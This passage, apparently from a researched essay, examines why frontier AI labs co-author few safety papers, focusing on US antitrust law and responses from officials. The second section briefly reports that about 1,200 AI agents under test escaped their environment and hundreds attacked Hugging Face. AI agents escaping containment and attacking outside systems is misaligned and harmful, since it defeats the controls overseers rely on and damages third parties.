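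The two comparisons could give different answers. In an invented example, drug companies have a ratio of 3 for safety papers and 1.5 for the rest, while AI labs have 2 and 0.5. The labs are less open than drug companies on safety, but safety makes a bigger difference to their behaviour, since their ratio is four times as high for safety papers as for the rest, compared with twice as high for drug companies.

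### Reasons the labs might really differ

If a better count did find a difference between the industries, several explanations would be possible, and they don't all point the same way.

One reason to expect more joint papers from AI labs than from drug companies is that an accident at one lab can damage the reputation of them all. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident as a sign that the whole industry's safeguards were inadequate. In the drug industry, a dangerous side effect usually harms one company's drug and may even send patients to a competitor's. Nobody seems to have tested whether shared reputational risk leads AI labs to work together on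 safety more than drug companies do.

Researchers who move between labs would have a similar effect on the count. *What holds AI safety together?* finds that authors with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of the quarter who do most to connect it. Job changes make some papers look joint when they are not, but they probably also make it easier for former colleagues to start real joint projects.

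AI labs have weaker patent protection than drug and chip companies, which should discourage joint papers. The effect is probably smaller for safety tests than for training methods, since a lab loses few customers when a rival's model becomes safer.

Labs may also publish less than they used to. That alone wouldn't change the ratio much, because publishing fewer papers also lowers the expected number of joint papers. The ratio would fall only if labs held back joint papers more than other papers, for example because two legal departments have to approve them.

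### What American law allows

The explanation the labs have offered most openly for their limited cooperation is fear of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

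Congress softened these rules for joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. A 1993 law extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A 2004 law extended it to organisations that set standards.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of the venture, they can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. If someone sues them and they win, they may recover their legal fees.

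The act covers experiments, model testing and the exchange of research information. It does not cover agreements to divide a market or restrict sales, or exchanges of price or cost information unless the research reasonably requires them. Felstead thinks it would probably protect labs that jointly designed tests meant to make models misbehave, or that shared methods for measuring a model's robustness. A joint experimental paper on the security of language models is close to these examples.

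The main difficulty is that the act protects companies "making or performing a contract", and two researchers who start an experiment over email may not have one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the notification procedure will generally not be available to labs, because formal contracts don't suit fast-moving work. This is convincing for a security flaw that several labs must fix within days, but less so for a research paper, which usually takes months and leaves time for lawyers to draft an agreement.

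Drug and chip companies work under the same act, so the act alone can't explain why American labs would publish together less. The reason could partly be that there are fewer leading labs. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines describing collaborations they would normally leave alone, such as joint research that at least three other independent research efforts could replace. Two of the 15 large drug companies could often have met that condition. Felstead doubts that the guidelines would help frontier labs.

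Drug companies had the agencies' guidelines for most of the period from 1995 to 2009, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, so AI labs have been without them since then.

### Felstead's argument about AI labs

Felstead argues that competition pushes labs to neglect safety, that working together would reduce the danger, and that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages them from doing so. Felstead concedes that testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and building models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably allow most such work under the rule of reason. But a lab may still decide that the cost of an investigation outweighs the benefit of a joint project.

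The legal danger is much greater when labs agree to stop or delay their work. Felstead considers four versions of a coordinated pause, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If each lab pauses voluntarily, without any agreement, the risk is small. If the labs sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal *per se*. If each lab makes a separate promise to the same outside auditor, the arrangement might still work like such an agreement, but the labs would have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason. A legally required pause does not violate antitrust law.

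Joint papers are at the safe end of this range. The contact between researchers could cause trouble if they also discussed release dates or prices.

To reduce the uncertainty, Felstead proposes extending the 1984 act to cover some safety pauses, or creating an exemption like the one Congress passed in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The agencies could also issue new guidelines. In a shorter article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead adds that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models because they feared attention from regulators. This is speculation, and a wish to keep unreleased products secret would explain their choice equally well.

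Better evidence that the law discourages cooperation comes from people in the industry. An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers' concerns are a central reason for limited cooperation. The article comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind a bill to change the law, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three labs, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. But acting together against competitors to stop distillation is legally more delicate than publishing an experiment.

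Senators Schiff and Banks introduced that bill in July 2026. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay.

### Replies to the antitrust argument

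Several current and former officials have rejected the idea that labs need an exemption, though they were responding to the labs' requests in general, not to Felstead's paper. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the current head, said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting.

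Woodward's offer is a challenge to the labs. The Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies whether it intends to act against a planned project, and Felstead sees no legal barrier to a lab using it. Felstead suggests labs may hold back because the department could decline to state its intentions, which would leave them worse off. Even if the department said it wouldn't act, private plaintiffs could still sue. Still, a lab that badly wanted to publish with a rival could ask, and research for a paper can wait for a reply more easily than urgent security work can.

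Others worry that labs would use an exemption against smaller competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But he also voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he is less hostile to cooperation than that remark suggests. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

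Some specialists support a middle position. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about rivals that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that such rivals need no exemption but guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

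Legal joint research can lead to an illegal agreement. Carmakers in Europe worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that its researchers may publish a safety test with a rival but must not agree with the rival on how safe their models need to be.

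The known joint papers are some evidence that antitrust fears don't prevent this kind of cooperation. Three of the four papers that rival labs have co-written since 2023 appeared after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. The number of safety papers also grew quickly in those years, so clearer rules might have led to more joint papers. But if the law were a major obstacle to publishing together, we would expect the labs to avoid joint experiments in particular, and the only one among the four came out in 2025, when no guidelines were in force.
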